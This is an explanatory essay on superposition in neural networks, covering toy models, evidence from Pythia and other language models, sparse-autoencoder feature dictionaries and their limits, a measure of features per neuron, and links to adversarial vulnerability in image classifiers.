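In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Their network again learned half the functions and ignored the other half when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 both total 1 when squared, but when raised to the fourth power,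 the four smaller errors total only 0.25. Spreading the error over many features therefore gives a lower loss than ignoring some of them. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to the same kind of solution.

In the resulting network, each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron has large weights from 10 to 12 features. The remaining weights are slightly negative, about −0.02. A feature with value 1 therefore activates only its own set of neurons, and the output layer identifies the feature from that set. When the feature is −1, its own neurons stay at zero and the others receive only about 0.02, so the hidden ReLU removes nearly all of the negative value, as the task requires.

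To test this explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. They also rebuilt the network from its code and three numbers: one for the large weights, one for the small weights and a scale for the output layer. The rebuilt version had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. A code designed by hand with low overlaps did equally well, so the exact choice of neurons for each feature mattered little. They could not fully explain the differences among the large weights.

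This is much better evidence than a low loss alone, but it comes from one small network with an unusual loss function. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so they don't represent two opposing camps. Anthropic's absolute-value network shared neurons under ordinary squared error, without a change to the loss. One possible reason is that its outputs pass through a ReLU with a bias, which can remove false readings. The compressed-computation network ends in a linear layer, so interference in the inactive outputs remains in the loss. The two experiments also differ in sparsity and in how important each feature is, so comparing them cannot show whether the output ReLU explains the difference.

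### Shared neurons without a shortage

In all of these trained examples, features outnumber neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can also form when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights may happen to connect two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections instead of separating the features. They call this incidental polysemanticity and find that its causes include regularisation (a training penalty that can make activations sparser) and noise in the neurons.

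Chance alone makes such coincidences common. If each of n features were assigned to one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs on the same neuron would be n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused. Bringing the expected number down to one would take 4,950 neurons, nearly 50 times the number of features.

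If features share neurons because the layer has too few, separating them lowers accuracy or requires a larger layer. If they share neurons by accident, different initial weights or a different training penalty might separate them without enlarging the layer.

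## Evidence from larger trained networks

In the toy models, features outnumber dimensions, their directions overlap, and a ReLU with a bias filters the interference. Each of these three properties needs separate evidence in a larger network, because overlapping directions do not prove that features outnumber dimensions, and a network may work despite interference or remove it without a ReLU. Researchers also have to estimate a trained network's features from its activations or use stand-ins, such as the words in its vocabulary.

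### Where a transformer could filter interference

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read the residual stream and add their results to it. Only the neurons inside an MLP layer have an activation function, so no ReLU acts on the residual stream itself.

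The residual stream corresponds to the hidden vector h in the ReLU output model. The neurons of a later MLP layer could filter interference using a bias and an activation function. Attention layers read the stream through linear maps, which have no such filter.

The comparison is imperfect for MLP layers too, because the toy model has one output for every feature. In the smallest of EleutherAI's open Pythia language models, each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons and takes its input from a 512-dimensional residual stream. If the stream stores more than 2,048 features, the layer cannot have a separate filtering neuron for each one.

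### Large weights and negative biases in early layers

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for traces of the filter in the weights of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first worked out what the filter should look like for features that are either on or off and never on together. Suppose n such features lie evenly spaced around a circle. The ReLU output model recovers each of them exactly if

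‖W_i‖² (1 − cos(360°/n)) = 1 and b_i = −‖W_i‖² cos(360°/n)

For n = 5, these are the values of the rescaled pentagon. With more features in the same plane, both the lengths and the biases grow quickly.

| Features in the plane | Length of each direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Tightly packed features should thus go with large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector and found this pattern mainly in the early layers. They infer that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. (The formula they print for the product gives only the bias, but the product also becomes more negative as n grows beyond four.)

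This finding is the closest of these to the ReLU-and-bias filter, but Gurnee and colleagues call it only suggestive. Their calculation assumes one neuron per feature, whereas they want to explain layers with fewer neurons than features. Pythia's neurons also use GeLU, which does not set all negative values to exactly zero.

Negative biases have another possible source. A neuron that detects the phrase "social security" computes the AND of two words, which requires a negative bias even without interference. Early layers probably combine many words into phrases, so they might need negative biases even if every phrase had its own neuron. A more direct test of superposition would weaken the biases and check whether unrelated features then cause false readings.

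### Phrases that share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues provide stronger evidence that features share neurons. They studied 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each compound, they searched for neurons that responded to the whole phrase but not to other phrases containing only one of its words. They found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly.

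On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". No single neuron was enough to identify "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. The phrase was thus encoded by several shared neurons, much like the features in the small compressed-computation network trained with the fourth-power loss.

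Two-word phrases suit this scheme well because only one can end at a given token. Two of them are therefore never active together, so collisions like those in the antipodal pair cannot occur. A neuron's activation must still distinguish the right phrase from the wrong ones.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these neurons were mixed simply because the network had rotated its features away from the neuron axes. They compared individual neurons with random combinations of neurons in four early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. The individual neurons predicted the compound words better, which suggests that features align with small sets of neurons. The comparison does not rule out the possibility that features share neurons by accident in a layer with enough neurons for all of them.

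The experiment also doesn't show that features outnumber neurons, since it tested only 21 phrases. Gurnee and colleagues base that claim on the enormous number of phrases, names and facts that language models recognise. For instance, they think GPT-3 likely has information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). This is plausible, but it is inferred from what the model can do, not from a count of the features in any layer.

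Some features appeared to have dedicated neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons responded almost exclusively to one context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the average loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. Dedicated neurons for common contexts are consistent with the toy models, where the most important features are the last to share dimensions. But Gurnee and colleagues could not rule out that these neurons also respond to very rare features.

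### Overlap and the scaling of loss with width

Language models' loss falls predictably as they grow. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that overlaps between feature directions explain much of this trend. Its toy experiments used the ReLU output model with 1,000 or 10,240 features that occurred at different frequencies.

The paper changed the weight decay to control how many features the model stored. With positive weight decay, the model stored only roughly the m most frequent features. With negative weight decay, which pulled the length of every direction towards 1, it stored all the features.

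If a model of width m drops features, its loss depends on how often the dropped ones occur. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2. With far more features than dimensions, the loss then falls only as 1/m^0.2, so doubling the width lowers it by about 13 per cent. If the model stores every feature, most of the loss comes from interference. The squared overlaps between feature directions shrink in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss.

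The experiments supported this prediction for different frequency distributions. With all features stored, the loss fell as 1/m^α, where α was 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies declined exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they declined linearly. The exponent rose well above 1 only when frequencies fell faster than about 1/i^1.5.

The paper then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the vector that the model's final layer uses to compute the token's score as that feature's direction. No token's vector had length zero, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the measurements were too noisy to fit a line to.

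This final layer has no ReLU and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The paper expands the resulting loss for small overlaps and finds that the part related to width is approximately proportional to the squares of the overlaps. The 1/m prediction therefore doesn't depend on the ReLU-and-bias filter, so a good fit to that prediction isn't evidence that language models use such a filter.

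To test the prediction, the paper measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

The fit used the same C and a for all models and texts, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ is the loss that greater width cannot remove, such as loss from the uncertainty of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models, imply a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

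### What the exponent leaves open

The fitted exponent is close to 1, but the wider models were also deeper, and the number of parameters grew approximately as m^2.5. The paper suggests that the losses due to limited width and limited depth should be similar in size if a model's proportions are close to optimal, but it does not establish how the loss depends on depth. Training models with the same depth and different widths would better isolate the effect of width.

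Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. The paper cites one in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out as the network gets wider. The paper argues that this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, which may not describe language models. Still, an exponent near 1 is not enough to show that superposition is the cause.

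The measured overlaps are also hard to interpret. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m too, so a decline at this rate doesn't show that training arranged the token vectors in any special way. The measured overlaps can also be far larger than 1/m. Luisto's average cosine similarity of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2, which uses the same token vectors for its input and output, implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.07, more than 50 times the 1/768 expected for random directions. A component common to all the vectors could explain the difference, but the toy model's calculation leaves it out.

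Tokens are convenient stand-ins for features because their number is known. But when designers choose a vocabulary larger than the final layer's width, such as 50,000 tokens for a few thousand dimensions, some of that layer's token vectors must overlap. This overlap can't be used to estimate how many concepts the earlier layers store.

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

To estimate the features inside a network, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. Its encoder computes the value of feature i as

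f_i = ReLU(V_i · h + b_i)

where V_i is a learned reading direction. Apart from the separate reading directions, this is the readout of the ReLU output model. The decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of learned feature directions, each scaled by its f_i, plus a constant vector. Training minimises the error in h and also penalises large feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. The toy model starts with known features and compresses them. A sparse autoencoder starts with the compressed vector and has to find the features.

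The encoder's biases can filter out interference, as the biases in the pentagon do. But the encoder is the researchers' tool, not part of the network. If its filter works, a ReLU and a bias are enough to read features from the layer, though the network's own later layers may read them differently.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results for three sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the learned directions were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

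| Directions in the dictionary | Never active | Remaining directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic did not disclose the model's width, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of directions per dimension. The ratio must be large, however, because even GPT-3 has only 12,288 dimensions.

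Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and any dictionary with more directions than dimensions will contain overlaps, whatever the network stores. The number of directions is therefore informative only if they match features that the network has. To check this, Templeton and colleagues tested what individual directions responded to. One responded to both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, even though the sparse autoencoder had been trained only on text. Changing a feature's value could also change the model's output in a way that matched the feature's description. However, the researchers chose the examples they presented in most detail because their meanings were clear, and they acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

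### Objections to the dictionaries

High scores on such tests may be weak evidence about the quality of the directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with sparse autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Random directions are unlikely to score well because of closeness to the network's own feature directions. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to any given feature direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it. Unless the small movements during training matter a great deal, the scores must have another cause. Activations may be so structured that a threshold on many different directions would pick out related texts.

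This objection undermines the use of dictionaries to count features more than it undermines superposition, because a layer may store many features that the method fails to find. Shi and colleagues also point out that recovered features are useful for detecting or changing behaviour in particular settings. But a direction can be useful without exactly matching one of the network's features, so usefulness alone does not support the count.

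*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists further problems, including duplicate features and features that change when the sparse autoencoder starts from different random weights. The autoencoder can also split one feature into several narrower ones, or let a narrow feature absorb part of a broader one, so that the broader one fails to respond where it should. Duplicates and splits inflate the feature count, while features the autoencoder misses lower it.

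Counting features is even harder if some are curved or need more than one dimension. For example, a network can store the angle of a clock hand in a plane as a cosine and a sine. A sparse autoencoder might cover the circle with 12 directions 30 degrees apart, each active for part of the circle. The dictionary would then have six directions per dimension, even though the plane stores only one angle and two dimensions are enough to store it.

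Grouping the 12 directions would correct the count in this case, but researchers would first need to know which directions belong together. A circular arrangement is not enough to show this, because the months in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* formed a circle even though they were separate features. Multidimensional features are compatible with superposition, since a layer could store many such circles in overlapping planes.

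Liu and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting individual directions. If two networks store the same n features in m dimensions, but along independent random directions, standard measures of similarity between their activations give a score of about m/(m + n). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the score is about 0.09, even though the features are identical. If sparse autoencoders recover the features, comparing the recovered values should give a higher score.

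Liu and colleagues report such an increase for pretrained vision and language models and describe it as consistent with superposition. This is useful evidence against the claim that dictionaries find nothing real, since there is no obvious reason for two unrelated sets of directions to match. However, the encoders also apply a ReLU and produce many more values than the layer has dimensions, which might raise the score for other reasons. Autoencoders with nearly random directions would again be a good control.

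### Measuring features per neuron

A measure of superposition should not depend simply on the size of the dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, therefore weight each feature by its share of the total activation. If q_i is the share of feature i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_i q_i ln q_i)

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Four features with equal shares have an F of 4. If one feature accounts for 70 per cent of the activation and the other three for 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6.

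In toy models, where the amount of superposition can be observed, the measure correlated with that amount at 0.94. In the smallest Pythia model, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. This agrees with the weight patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found there, even though the two methods have little in common apart from the family of models. Networks trained to compress algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, possibly because their inputs were not sparse.

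Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This interpretation is questionable for rare features, which add little to F. A layer could store thousands of them in superposition and still have an F below its number of neurons if a few common features accounted for most of the activation. Errors in the sparse autoencoder also affect the measure. In the clock example, 12 equally active directions would give a score of 6 for a single angle in a plane.

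### Adversarial vulnerability

Overlapping features could also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes a large error. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model's vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

The Gram matrix shows why. Suppose an attacker may change the feature values by a vector of length ε. If all directions are orthogonal and have length 1, the readout for feature i can change by at most ε. If they overlap, the attacker can change every overlapping feature slightly, with signs chosen so that all the interference adds up. The largest possible change is then

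ε √( Σ_j (W_i · W_j)² )

For a tight frame of unit vectors, this equals ε√(n/m), or 3.2ε with ten features per dimension. The ReLU passes on the full change if feature i is active and stays above the threshold. Training does little to protect against this, because sparse inputs almost never contain so many small activations at once.

In a real network, an attacker can change pixels or words but cannot set the features directly. Shi and colleagues still count Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026) among those who attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* connects attacks to how the features are arranged. It also finds that separately trained models can arrive at similar arrangements when inputs are strongly correlated, which would help explain why an attack designed for one network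 often works on another.

If superposition causes the vulnerability, making a network more robust should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. They used several types of image classifier, including ResNet-18, on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

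Adversarial training reduced the effective number of features when the task was difficult or the network small, as predicted. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, it could increase that number while making the network more robust. Bereska and colleagues conclude that more superposition does not always mean more vulnerability.

A narrower version of the claim could still hold despite this result. F depends on how activation is divided among features, not on how strongly their directions overlap or whether the overlaps affect the final classification. A robust network might store additional features along directions that barely interfere with its decision. To test this, researchers would need to change the overlaps in a trained classifier while keeping its features and accuracy the same.
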